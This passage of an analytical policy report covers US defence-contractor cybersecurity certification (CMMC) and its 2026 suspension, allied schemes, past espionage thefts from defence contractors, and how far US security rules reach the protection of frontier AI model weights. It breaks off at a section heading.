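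American officials call such material controlled unclassified information. *About CMMC*, a web page of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), quotes the legal definition. It covers information that the government, or a company acting on its behalf, creates or holds, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows an agency to protect. A less sensitive category, federal contract information, covers other non-public information that the government provides, or a company generates for it, under a contract. Model weights that a developer trained for its own business would normally fall outside both definitions.

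The Pentagon began requiring contractors to secure their networks after spies stole a good deal of unclassified defence data. It later created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check that contractors had done so. CMMC covers only unclassified systems, so a company that also does classified work may need both a CMMC status and a facility clearance.

### How the American scheme grades companies

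CMMC has three levels. Most of its requirements come from two publications by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body.

| Level | Information held | Requirements | Assessor under the full scheme | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 basic safeguards | The company, every year | No change |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110, from NIST SP 800-171 | The company or an accredited outside firm, every three years | The company only |
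| 3 | Some controlled unclassified information | The same 110, plus 24 from NIST SP 800-172 | Pentagon assessors, every three years | Contracts may not require it |

Level 1 requires basic safeguards such as limiting who can log on, controlling physical access to computers, and running anti-malware software. Level 2 is much more detailed and adds subjects such as monitoring the network and responding to attacks. Level 3 adds requirements to address "advanced persistent threats", the industry's term for skilled, patient intruders who often work for a state.

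A company can obtain a Level 2 status before it meets all 110 requirements. According to the Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program (CMMC) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), it must score at least 88 out of a possible 110 points and already meet six requirements that the Pentagon considers critical. It then has 180 days to fix the rest and gets one attempt at the final check, which it carries out itself if it also did the original assessment. If it fails, it loses the status and has to start again.

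The company must also have an up-to-date system security plan, which describes its network and how it meets each requirement. Without one, it cannot receive a score.

Every year a company official, the "affirming official", must confirm to the Pentagon that the company still complies. This person bears the legal and contractual risk if the statement is wrong, and decides whether a change to the network is big enough to need a new assessment. If the Eindhoven plant had passed with no Wi-Fi and then installed it, the plant would need a new assessment, because nobody would have assessed the Wi-Fi requirements. Replacing an old firewall with a better one would not require a new assessment. Many changes fall between these two examples, and the affirming official has an incentive to consider them minor.

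The requirements also apply to subcontractors. If the plant sends the bracket to another firm for hardening and that firm needs the drawing on its computers, it must also meet Level 2.

The Pentagon does not publish a list of companies that have passed. Its own procurement officers can look up a company's results, and companies may share theirs with business partners. An ally that wanted an American supplier's results would probably have to ask the supplier or the Pentagon.

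### The phase that did not start

CMMC took a long time to reach contracts. The Pentagon published a proposed rule in December 2023 and a final one in October 2024, according to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. It needed a separate rule, published in September 2025, to put the requirements into contracts. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and consisted mostly of self-assessments. Phase 2 was due on 10 November 2026 and would have made outside assessments at Level 2 much more common. Phase 3 would have added the Pentagon's own assessments at Level 3.

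On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase 2 and the later phases and set up a task force to review the whole scheme within 60 days. The requirements stayed in force, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026). Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements, report cyber incidents within 72 hours and post their self-assessment scores. But during the suspension, officials may not ask for an outside assessment at Level 2 or a government one at Level 3, according to National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* (2026).

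The Pentagon's main reason for the pause was cost. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the department cited US Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small company that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the two groups of companies are similar, suspending outside assessment removes only about a third of the larger cost.

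Other figures are much lower. At a congressional hearing on 18 November 2026, covered in MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, Lyndon Lattie of the five-person company SmartCert said he had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, an outside assessor and any necessary repairs. These numbers are hard to compare because people disagree about which costs to count. The Pentagon's guidance leaves out the cost of security measures that contracts already required before CMMC, but a small company that had never taken those measures would include it.

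Some of the cost comes from careless marking by the government. Witnesses at the hearing complained that officials mark whole packages of data as controlled when only a small part is sensitive, so companies have to protect all of it. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a Georgia manufacturer, said engineering drawings "can't be neatly separated or redacted" for subcontractors that do work such as heat treatment. According to Lattie, the Pentagon's task force had concluded that clearer marking could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. He and another witness also proposed secure online workspaces, where suppliers could use sensitive files without building their own systems to store them.

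The review received more than 1,100 written responses, and over half favoured putting the scheme on hold and reforming it to some degree. The Pentagon made the suspension firmer before the review finished, issuing a binding instruction on 3 September to remove outside assessments from current tenders and existing contracts. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. Phase 2 was still on hold at the time of the November hearing.

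### What a company's own word is worth

The suspension makes the Pentagon rely more on attestation, although the Pentagon still carries out some assessments itself. The main penalty for a false statement comes from the False Claims Act, a US law that lets the government recover money from anyone who knowingly submits false claims for payment. A contractor that bills the government while knowingly failing to meet its contract's security terms may be breaking this law even if nobody has stolen anything.

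In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with the defence and aerospace contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes the allegations, which concerned work for the US Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA between January 2018 and October 2024. The companies allegedly had no proper system security plans for much of that time, left required controls unfinished and submitted inaccurate assessments. From February 2023 they allegedly kept engineering and manufacturing documents with an outside cloud provider without making sure it met the government's security requirements.

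These were allegations that the companies settled, and one case can't show how common false assessments are. The government also did not allege any particular cyberattack. But if its account is right, the Pentagon relied on inaccurate statements from a missile defence contractor for years. The settlement came almost nine years after the alleged false claims began, and an ally that had relied on the same statements would have learned of the problem only then.

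Supporters of CMMC argue that outside assessment exists to address this weakness. The allegations against ILC are a good example, since an outside assessor would need the system security plan to produce a score and would quickly notice if there was none. The Cyber AB, the private body that accredits the assessors, told the Pentagon's review that its market-based approach was "the converse of bureaucracy", but it also supported changes to reduce unnecessary cost and duplicated paperwork.

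Many companies seem to agree that outside assessment is useful. In a survey described in MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026), 78.2 percent of contractors were still working towards certification or already held a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor. Redspin, which ran the survey, employs CMMC assessors, so it has an interest in the result. Companies may also be continuing because their customers expect it. Only 23.3 percent of the main contractors in the survey were relaxing their demands on subcontractors, so the Eindhoven plant might still need an outside certificate to satisfy an American customer, even though the Pentagon no longer requires one.

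Outside assessment also has limits. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, called compliance a "point in time check" and said it "doesn't equal security". She also said CMMC did not address how to make a manufacturing line resilient to attack. Under the full scheme, an assessor would come only once every three years, and the company would vouch for itself in between. ILC's alleged use of the cloud provider lasted about 20 months, so it could have begun and ended between two visits. An assessor would probably still catch long-standing failures such as a missing plan.

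### Allied schemes and American refusal

Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia also check how defence suppliers protect their computers, but each does it differently. Canada's programme is the closest to CMMC, with three levels and a Canadian version of the same NIST standard. Britain's Defence Cyber Certification uses its Ministry of Defence's own standard. Australia's Defence Industry Security Program also covers a company's management, staff and buildings, so it resembles a facility clearance more than CMMC does.

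The United States accepts no foreign scheme in place of its own. Summit 7, a company that advises contractors on CMMC, quotes James Gillooley of the Pentagon's CMMC office in its article *Does My International Company Have to Do CMMC?* as saying in May 2025, "No reciprocity. Period." The Pentagon's guidance a year later still applied the requirements to every company working under a contract that includes them, "whether domestic or international". A British supplier that did well under its own government's scheme would therefore still have to go through the American process.

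American officials do let allies take part in that process. People and firms of any nationality can apply to become CMMC assessors if they meet the requirements, so a Dutch firm could in principle assess the plant near Eindhoven.

The Defense Contract Management Agency's *International Joint Assessment Business Rules* (2025) describe how allied governments can also join some of the Pentagon's own assessments of foreign companies. If the Pentagon assessed the Eindhoven plant, the Dutch government could send assessors who had completed the same training as the Americans. They would help with the assessment and write their notes in English, and their government would supply an interpreter. The Dutch would receive a copy of the report, and officials from both countries would hear any appeal by the plant. But the American team leader would make the final decision on whether the plant met each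 requirement. The process needs at least 90 days' notice.

This gives the Dutch much less authority than they have over clearances, where they investigate the plant and decide on their own whether to clear it. The US government therefore accepts a Dutch decision on whether a plant can hold US secrets, but insists on deciding for itself when the plant handles unclassified drawings.

### Why clearances cross borders more easily

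Different standards explain some of this. The Pentagon still assesses companies against Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171, and those that have moved to the latest version, Revision 3, must also meet any requirements found only in Revision 2. Canada based its version on Revision 3, so a Canadian certificate could leave similar gaps. But rules for protecting classified information also differ between countries, and the Dutch and American governments solved that problem in 1960 by promising "substantially the same degree of protection". They could presumably compare two lists of computer controls and write down the differences.

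Doubts about the assessors may matter more. When the Netherlands clears a plant, a government body makes the decision, and NATO inspects how well the country protects the alliance's information. Under CMMC, private firms would do most Level 2 assessments and be paid by the companies they assess. The Pentagon controls this risk by deciding who may become an assessor, but it has no control over who becomes one in a foreign scheme. It could accept foreign assessors' work after checking the bodies that accredit them, much as it surveys foreign security authorities. The joint assessments could be a cautious start, since they let American officials see how their allies' assessors work.

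Legal responsibility is a weaker explanation, because American officials could accept a foreign certificate and still require the company's annual affirmation as a condition of the contract. The affirmation would give them a named person at the company to answer for its statements, which the certificate alone would not. The Justice Department might find it harder to pursue a company in the Netherlands than one in the United States, but that would be true whoever carried out the assessment.

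The most important difference is probably that no government guarantees the certificate. The security agreements make the Dutch state answerable for American secrets in its territory, but they do not cover unclassified American information. If someone stole the bracket drawing, the plant's contract would require it to report the theft, but the Dutch government would have made no promise about the drawing. An ally relying on CMMC would have a similar problem, because the programme's rule, published in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States.

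NATO's rules for RESTRICTED information suggest that an agreement between governments can make up for fairly light checks. RESTRICTED documents are probably about as sensitive as many unclassified American drawings, yet the allies let a British company hold them without a clearance. This is possible partly because the allies have agreed on minimum requirements and customers have a right to audit.

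Two governments could write a similar agreement for unclassified data on company networks, but each would need an authority that checked those networks and could answer questions about them. The United States was building up such checks until July 2026, but for most contractors it could now pass on little more than the company's own assessment.

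## Thefts from cleared contractors and what clearances missed

Spies and dishonest employees have stolen a good deal of allied military technology from the companies that make it. The public record gives some idea of which checks failed, but it often leaves out who discovered a theft and whether the victim held a facility clearance. Boeing and L3Harris, which lost data in two of the cases below, are large American contractors that do classified work. A small Australian engineering firm that lost data on the F-35 fighter may never have needed a clearance.

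### Four thefts

Su Bin, a Chinese citizen living in Canada, ran a business that supplied aircraft equipment. In March 2016 he admitted conspiring with two people in China to steal files from American defence companies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin*, one of the two broke into a company's network and emailed Su a list of its files. Su marked the useful ones in yellow, and the hacker copied them. Su translated some of the material into Chinese. He hoped to sell it, so the group wrote reports on its value. Chinese military officers took part in the hacking, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced*.

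The thieves broke into Boeing servers that held the detailed files needed to make parts for the C-17 military transport aircraft, for which Boeing was the main contractor. CBS News' *Chinese businessman sentenced in U.S. hacking case* reports that they also targeted the F-22 and F-35 fighters. Su sent his partners contact details for people at a European company. Several allied air forces fly the C-17 or the F-35, so the damage probably reached beyond the United States. Some of the documents carried export-control warnings, but the facts Su admitted include nothing about classified information or about who noticed the thefts. The conspiracy began in October 2008. Police arrested Su in Canada in July 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and he received a 46-month sentence.

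The Australian theft happened much further down the supply chain. In 2016 an intruder copied about 30 gigabytes of data from an aerospace engineering firm four levels of subcontracting below companies such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Mitchell Clarke of the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, described the case in a talk covered by iTnews. The data concerned the F-35, the P-8 submarine-hunting aircraft, the C-130 transport, a guided bomb and several Australian naval vessels. One ship drawing was detailed enough to show that the captain's chair was a metre from the navigator's.

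US arms export rules restricted who could have the stolen data, but a spokesman for the F-35 programme said none of it was classified (Morris, 2017). The firm had passed vetting to work on American military projects, though Clarke did not consider that vetting particularly thorough. One person ran all of the firm's computers and had been in the job for nine months.

The firm did not discover the theft itself. An unnamed "partner organisation" knew about the intrusion in July 2016, the month it happened, but did not get legal and regulatory permission to tell Australian officials until November. The intruder was still active on the network then, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC, 2017). When the officials arrived at the firm's offices, staff suspected a scam and called two official hotlines, which both told them it definitely was one.

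In January and February 2018, hackers stole 614 gigabytes of data from a contractor working for a US Navy undersea warfare research centre. The Washington Post's *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare* relied on unnamed officials, who said investigators blamed China's Ministry of State Security. The stolen material included plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile, sensor data, information from submarine radio rooms about cryptographic systems, and an electronic warfare library.

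All this was on an unclassified network, although the officials said the material would count as classified once combined. Thousands of sensor readings could show a Chinese captain how close he can get before an American submarine hears him, even though a single reading may reveal very little. The officials did not name the contractor, and the article does not say who noticed the theft or how quickly. It does not name any ally that lost its own data, but it reports fears that China's progress could make it harder for the United States to defend its allies in Asia.

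Peter Williams, an Australian, had insider access as general manager of Trenchant, a unit of L3Harris that develops exploits, which are programs that use software flaws to get into other people's computers. Over three years he took at least eight exploits or components of them and sold them to a Russian broker. The exploits and components were meant only for the US government and select allies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. The broker's customers included the Russian government, and CyberScoop reported that details read out in court pointed to a firm called Operation Zero as the broker.

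Williams pleaded guilty in 2025 and was sentenced to 87 months in prison in February 2026. He admitted causing his employer an estimated $35 million in losses, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026). He was charged with theft of trade secrets, which does not establish whether any of the material was classified. It is also unclear how investigators identified him. Lawfare cites a press report that Trenchant had been investigating a possible leak and that a different researcher had lost his job in early 2025.

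This case is the closest of the four to a theft of model weights, because an exploit, like a set of weights, is a finished product. Trenchant's intended allied customers could also have become targets of its products.

### What the Senate learned about reporting

The best public evidence on how information about a theft is shared comes from a single American inquiry, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors*, which the committee adopted in March 2014. US Transportation Command moves troops and equipment around the world and relies heavily on private airlines and shipping companies. The committee began the inquiry in April 2013 to learn how much the command knew about break-ins at these contractors.

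The committee identified about 50 successful intrusions or other cyber events in the year beginning June 2012. At least 20 were successful intrusions by skilled, patient attackers of the kind that often work for states, and investigators attributed all 20 to China. In one case, the Chinese military got into several systems aboard a commercial ship that the command had hired. The command knew of two of the 20 intrusions. Some passages of the report put that figure at one because they count smaller groups of intrusions.

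Other parts of the government knew much more. The counts below overlap and cover slightly different periods, and some include attempts that may not have succeeded.

| Who knew | Intrusions or events linked to skilled attackers | Of these, known to the command |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | 15 | 1 |
| Air Force investigators | 11 | 1 |
| Pentagon cyber crime centre | 10, two of them only suspected | 1 |
| Defense Security Service | At least 7 | 0 |
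| Three contractors questioned by the committee | 11 | 1 |

Since 2010 the command had included a clause in its contracts requiring companies to report certain intrusions. The clause applied to more than 80 companies, and by August 2013 the command had received two reports under it. Both came from companies that did not believe they had to report, and one said it had done so out of "an abundance of caution".

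The clause covered intrusions that "affect" Pentagon information. The command meant any intrusion into a system that stored or carried such information, but one airline thought the clause applied only if the intruder had copied or damaged the information. None of the contractors that discussed the clause with the committee read it as the command did.

The committee also asked 11 contractors what had happened to them in the first half of 2013. Eight were not aware of any intrusions, which, as the committee pointed out, does not mean they had none. The other three listed 32, including one from that August:

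- A technology company had 24 of them. Its contract included the clause only as an option, which the command had never taken up.
- A second technology company had four. It thought the clause applied to a single subcontractor's network, then found contract documents on its own systems and on several other subcontractors' networks. It had reported the intrusions to the Pentagon's cyber crime centre, but between four and nearly seven months after discovering them. The centre's agreement with contractors called for a first report within 72 hours or as soon as reasonably practicable.
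- An airline had four and reported one, although it had decided that none met the threshold.

Within the government, officials had mostly imagined the obstacles to sharing information or had never tried to remove them. Pentagon agencies needed the FBI's permission to pass on what it told them, and none asked for it in these cases. The committee found no rule that should have prevented them from warning the command. The command did not send the FBI a list of its contractors until 30 January 2014, when the inquiry was nearly over. It listed 80 names without indicating which companies mattered most.

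An ally should probably worry most about the Defense Security Service (now DCSA), the agency that would have answered the Dutch ministry's question about the plant in Ohio. It could confirm that it knew of eight intrusions at companies on the FBI's list, but its records were too incomplete to show whether they were the same intrusions the FBI had found. If the Dutch had asked whether anyone had recently broken into a particular contractor's network, the service might have unknowingly given a wrong answer.

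Gillis's *Hackers enter systems of TRANSCOM contract carriers* reports that the committee responded with a bill that would make the Pentagon designate "operationally critical contractors" and tighten their duty to report intrusions by governments. FCW's *Transportation Command upbeat in cyber progress report* (2015) describes how the command's leader and his proposed successor, who both had an interest in reporting progress, told the same committee in July 2015 that matters had improved significantly.

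The Navy's experience suggests that the wider problem lasted for years. In October 2018 the Secretary of the Navy ordered a review after several significant losses of classified and sensitive information. According to Federal News Network, the reviewers wrote that the defence industry "continues to hemorrhage critical data" and complained that the Navy had responded lethargically. During the review, the Navy issued extra guidance, *Defense Industrial Base Incident Reporting Requirements* (2019), on reporting incidents at contractors.

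### Which failures a better certificate would fix

Five kinds of failure appear in these cases or could easily have contributed to them. A better certificate here means one based on an outside assessment of the whole network that holds the data, such as the assessments the Pentagon suspended in July 2026.

| Failure | Example | Would a better certificate help? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data outside the clearance's scope | The US Navy's undersea warfare data | Yes, if someone has identified the data as worth protecting |
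| A weak subcontractor | The Australian firm | Yes, if the requirement reaches that far down |
| A trusted insider | Peter Williams | Very little |
| Late notice | Australia's wait from July to November 2016 | No |
| Controls that lapse after approval | No clear example among the four thefts | Only if someone checks between assessments |

The case for certificates is strongest for weaknesses the clearance did not cover. An assessor visiting the Australian firm would have had a good chance of noticing an out-of-date server connected to the internet and an administrator password shared by every machine. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends eight basic security measures. According to ACSC, correct use of these measures would have prevented or limited the harm in every compromise it had investigated for several years. The directorate wrote the list, so it is not a neutral judge, and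 correct use is demanding for a company with one IT employee. Still, the claim suggests that many intruders succeed because of ordinary neglect, which an outside assessor can find.

A certificate protects only the data that someone has decided it should cover. The Senate committee found this problem among airlines that promise the Pentagon their aircraft in wartime. More than 57 percent of the long-range passenger capacity promised for 2011, as the command measured its value, came from airlines that did almost no such flying for the Pentagon that year. These airlines held very little Pentagon information, so an intruder could have gained lasting access to their booking and scheduling systems without triggering the duty to report, even though the command would have depended on those systems in a war.

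In the Navy-commissioned *Cybersecurity Readiness Review*, Bayer, O'Connor and colleagues (2019) argued that the Navy should protect whatever its rivals want, which was more than it protected at the time. This test is sensible but hard to put into a contract. It would cover an AI developer's weights, which no official has marked, but it would also cover much else, and small suppliers already object to the cost of protecting what the government does mark.

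A certificate would have done little to stop Williams. It might have confirmed that Trenchant limited access to its exploits and recorded who copied them, but a general manager can usually access what his staff produce and may be among those who receive the warnings. Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from around 2007 until the mid-2010s, so an allied government had presumably vetted him carefully. As with Herman Simm in Estonia, past vetting did not predict what he would do later. Requiring a second person to approve every copy would help more, provided the rule also applied to the general manager.

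Late notice of a theft has little to do with a company's defences. The Australian firm could have held every available certificate and still not heard from the partner organisation before November. The remedy would be an agreement that gives governments legal permission in advance to warn each other within days. Existing security agreements require a host government to report the loss of an ally's classified information, but the F-35 data was not classified and the organisation that knew about the theft was not the host.

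There is little evidence on lapsed controls. The Australian firm's weaknesses may have developed after it passed vetting, or the vetting may have missed them. Its server software was presumably current when installed, and a certificate valid for three years would allow plenty of time for it to become outdated.

### The limits of a company's word

The threat of a settlement like ILC's probably keeps some companies honest. But most of the companies in the Senate inquiry don't seem to have lied. Eight told the committee that they were not aware of any intrusions, which may well have been true. A company that hasn't noticed a theft can sincerely sign a statement that its data is safe. It would probably not be liable under the False Claims Act, which covers deliberate lies and reckless statements but not honest mistakes.

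Companies may also be wrong about what they hold. Before the technology company found contract documents outside its subcontractor's network, it would have accurately described the wrong computers. An outside assessor could have made the same mistake by accepting the company's description of where the data was.

The problem grows with each level of subcontracting, since a main contractor often knows its distant suppliers only through the companies in between. The customer at the top is told only that everyone has complied. Suppose four companies in a chain each vouch for the next, and each is right nine times out of ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four are right is about 66 percent (0.9^4). The real figures are unknown, and mistakes probably cluster, because a careless company is likely to choose careless suppliers.

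Even an accurate attestation doesn't cover what the staff intend or what other governments have noticed, so an ally needs a way to learn of intrusions without relying on the company. In the Australian case, the warning came from outside the company. The FBI told 16 of the 79 contractors in the Senate inquiry that someone had broken into their networks or targeted them.

### What the known cases cannot show

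Defenders of the clearance system can fairly object that a list of thefts doesn't measure how well the system works. If a vetting officer turns down an applicant who would have sold secrets, or a spy gives up on a well-guarded plant, there is no court case and usually no news story. There were more than 10,000 cleared contractors at the time of the Senate inquiry, so a handful of famous thefts reveals very little about the typical contractor.

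A fair test would compare thefts from similar companies with and without clearances. This would be difficult because cleared companies have more worth stealing and so attract more skilled thieves. They might lose more data than uncleared companies even if the clearance helped a great deal. The Senate's figures do not solve this problem, because the inquiry examined how well information about intrusions was shared, and many of the victims were airlines, shippers and technology firms whose ordinary business networks a clearance would not have covered.

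The same defenders can add that three of the four thefts involved data that was unclassified or that nobody has publicly described as classified. According to ACSC, state hackers target defence contractors partly to get information that would be difficult to take from more secure government networks. If hackers choose the easier network, the stricter protection elsewhere probably has some effect, which may be evidence in favour of the rules for classified information.

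That argument has a weakness, because a theft from a well-protected network may be harder to discover. ACSC admitted that its view of sophisticated attackers was limited and that the true scale of espionage against Australia might never be known. Clarke said his team often finished an investigation without knowing what, if anything, the intruder had taken. The losses that prompted the Navy's review also included classified information as well as sensitive material.

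An ally can also take little comfort from a clearance system that worked as designed while the data was stolen by another route. If the Navy's undersea warfare contractor held a facility clearance, a government that asked about the company in December 2017, a month before the thefts began, could have received a prompt, correct and favourable reply.

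## What existing security rules reach at AI developers

An ally that asks about an AI developer's clearance could get a correct answer that has nothing to do with the model it is worried about. Suppose a California company sells a commercial model to millions of people and also has a Pentagon contract to adapt it for military analysts. If the Dutch authority asked whether the company held a SECRET clearance, DCSA could truthfully say yes. But the company would hold that clearance because of its Pentagon work, so the Dutch authority would learn almost nothing about how it guards its commercial weights.

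### One company under two sets of rules

Suppose 40 of the company's engineers do the Pentagon work. They hold personnel clearances, work in approved rooms and use a computer system that DCSA has authorised for SECRET. Several thousand colleagues build the commercial model on ordinary office networks and in a cloud company's data centres. The industrial security rules hardly apply to these colleagues, because under the Code of Federal Regulations DCSA's reviews verify that a company is protecting classified information, and the commercial side has none.

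The company could not get everyone cleared as a precaution. The Code limits requests for personnel clearances to the minimum number of employees the classified work requires, and it forbids companies to build up "a cache of cleared employees". An engineer who can copy the commercial weights but doesn't need access to classified information does not qualify for a clearance.

The military and commercial models may be nearly the same. If the cleared engineers trained a copy of the commercial model further on SECRET reports, the new version would probably count as classified, because anyone who puts classified information into a new form must carry over its marking. The original commercial model would stay unmarked. A thief who wanted the model's general abilities rather than the contents of the reports could get most of those abilities from the original, which would probably be easier to steal.

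Cleared companies' duty to report espionage to the FBI does extend to their commercial work, because it covers all their locations and is not limited to classified information. A cleared developer that caught a foreign spy copying its commercial weights would probably have to report it, with a copy to DCSA. But the security agreements would not oblige American officials to tell the Dutch, who would have lost no classified information of their own. The company would also have to notice the spy, and many of the contractors in the Senate inquiry might not have.

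### Which developers hold clearances

Frontier developers work with some of the more secretive parts of the US government, but that does not establish that any particular developer has a facility clearance. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which helps maintain the American nuclear arsenal, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. The laboratory presumably has its own copy of the weights and can guard it as closely as anything else on the machine, but this does not protect the copies OpenAI keeps elsewhere.

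Anthropic's relations with the Pentagon have been much worse. In February 2026 the company insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude models to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of US citizens. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded by declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). Many agencies kept using Claude in some way, and by September the dispute was in federal court.

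DCSA can end a company's clearance when the company no longer needs access to secrets. If Anthropic held a clearance and lost its classified contracts, the clearance could lapse even though the company's security had not changed. Mythos, the model that has worried governments most, would still be just as dangerous if stolen. An ally could therefore lose an official finding about a developer because of a dispute over contract terms.

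There appears to be no public list of cleared AI developers, and developers' publicity is of limited help in finding out who is cleared. The Code bans companies from advertising a clearance, but they can still advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance, so outsiders can sometimes guess. DCSA may also grant a limited clearance for a single, narrowly defined contract. It confirms such a clearance only to the agency that requested it, so an ally asking about the developer might get no confirmation.

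### Why officials can't simply classify the weights

If American officials could mark the commercial weights SECRET, the existing system of cleared staff, authorised computers and inspections would apply to them. The weights would probably qualify by subject matter. The White House's *Classified National Security Information* (Executive Order 13526) includes among its categories technological matters relating to national security and the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure. A model that can find unknown flaws in every major operating system would arguably fit both.

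Ownership is the obstacle, because the order applies only to information that the US government owns, controls or produced, or that someone else produced for it. Partial government ownership is enough. For material that a cleared contractor develops outside its classified contracts, the Code also requires that the material incorporate classified information the contractor has already seen. A company that trains a model with its own money on public text and its own data would normally meet neither condition.

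A company can own a discovery that is relevant to national security. Anthropic has said that it found a method that quantum computers could use even against encryption designed to resist them, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. If a government mathematician had found the method, officials could have classified it from the start, because cryptology is one of the order's categories, but Anthropic announced it. CBS News notes that any code-breaking methods the developers discover may be vulnerable to theft, so an ally might want these privately owned secrets protected as well as model weights.

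The order also bars officials from classifying information to restrain competition, and requires them to leave it unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. If officials classified one developer's model but not a rival's, that developer would surely cite the competition rule.

A cleared contractor that believes something it developed should be classified must protect the material accordingly and submit it to the agency concerned, which has 30 days to decide. A cautious developer could therefore submit its model weights, but the agency would still have to find some government claim to them before classifying them.

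### Ways round the ownership rule

The government's most direct way around this would be to acquire such a claim by contract. If the Pentagon paid for part of a training run, took a share in the resulting weights and supplied some classified data, officials could probably classify the model. The company could then run the model only on authorised systems, and it might not be able to sell access to the public. The Code defines access as the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information, and some of the model's answers might give users that opportunity.

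A milder contract could leave the weights unclassified and require the developer to protect every copy to a set standard, much as defence contracts do for controlled unclassified information. This seems far more practical, though it would bind only developers that wanted the contract.

Atomic energy law is an exception to the ownership rule. According to the Code, the Department of Energy may classify Restricted Data that a private party generates. If a developer's files or a model's answers revealed how to design a nuclear weapon, the department might be able to classify that information even though the government had never owned it. Classifying an entire set of weights because the model could explain bomb design, along with thousands of other subjects, would be a much bolder step. The Dutch would also gain less than they might expect, because their 1960 exchange with the United States does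 not cover Restricted Data.

Invention secrecy orders look even less promising. They let the US government bar an inventor from disclosing the contents of a patent application, but a developer can keep its weights as a trade secret and never apply for a patent. Export controls apply to private property, as Anthropic learned in June 2026, but they govern who may receive a model, not how well its owner guards it.

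The industrial security rules also contain a programme for companies that run critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security can arrange clearances for some of their staff and share classified information with them to improve their cybersecurity. It also oversees security and does much of the work that a company's own security officer would normally do. A developer in the programme could receive classified warnings about hackers without first winning a defence contract.

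CSIS wants the government to designate frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, partly so that they receive more threat intelligence and faster help after an attack. The case for this is fairly strong, given how often the Senate inquiry found that officials knew about intrusions and failed to pass the information on. However, the programme protects the government's warnings, not the developer's weights, and a company could receive a warning and do nothing about it.

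### Partnerships with willing companies

The US government has also tried persuasion. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about getting the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use AI faster. Section 4(c) directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI. The agencies may offer several kinds of help:

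- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint red-team exercises, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses
- assistance with vetting staff
- security research that companies could not undertake alone
- better physical and computer security at data centres
- technical support like that given to defence suppliers

This list covers the commercial side of a developer much better than a facility clearance does. It includes data centres and the vetting of staff, whether or not they need access to government secrets. It also covers distillation, in which someone queries a model repeatedly and uses the answers to train an imitation. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that in April the White House accused China of doing this on an "industrial scale". Industrial security rules would be nearly useless against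 distillation, because the attacker only has to pose as an ordinary customer and never needs the weights file.

Section 4(c) is weak because companies can decline to take part and the agencies can choose which kinds of help to offer. It sets no minimum standard, such as a level on RAND's scale from SL1 to SL5, and gives inspectors no right to enter a data centre. The help with vetting could range from a full background investigation to a quick check of government records. An ally told that a developer was a partner would learn that the developer had accepted some help, but not whether its security was good.

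The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to develop the partnerships. There seems to be no public account of which companies had joined by then. Some may well have joined without a public announcement, since the memorandum does not require the agencies to announce partners and provides for a classified annex on sensitive matters. Two days after the deadline, Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported that the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency had no visible role in a new White House AI task force. It is unclear whether the task force is connected to the partnerships.

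Another part of the memorandum, Section 5(e), might eventually be more useful to allies. It gave officials the same 120 days to write baseline AI security practices for the national security agencies, with the expectation that they would publish them. The practices would bind the agencies, not developers, but an agency could write them into its contracts. If the practices are published, an ally could at least read them and ask a developer whether it applied the same practices to its commercial models.

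Vinh Nguyen, who used to lead AI adoption at the National Security Agency, sees the memorandum as an attempt to manage dependence on private companies. "The national security enterprise runs on AI infrastructure it does not own," he writes in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz, 2026), a pair of assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations. The government therefore offers lucrative contracts and security partnerships, and threatens to end the contracts of companies that repeatedly act against its policy. These incentives give it real influence over companies that want government business, but much less over those that don't need it.

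### The voluntary review of new models

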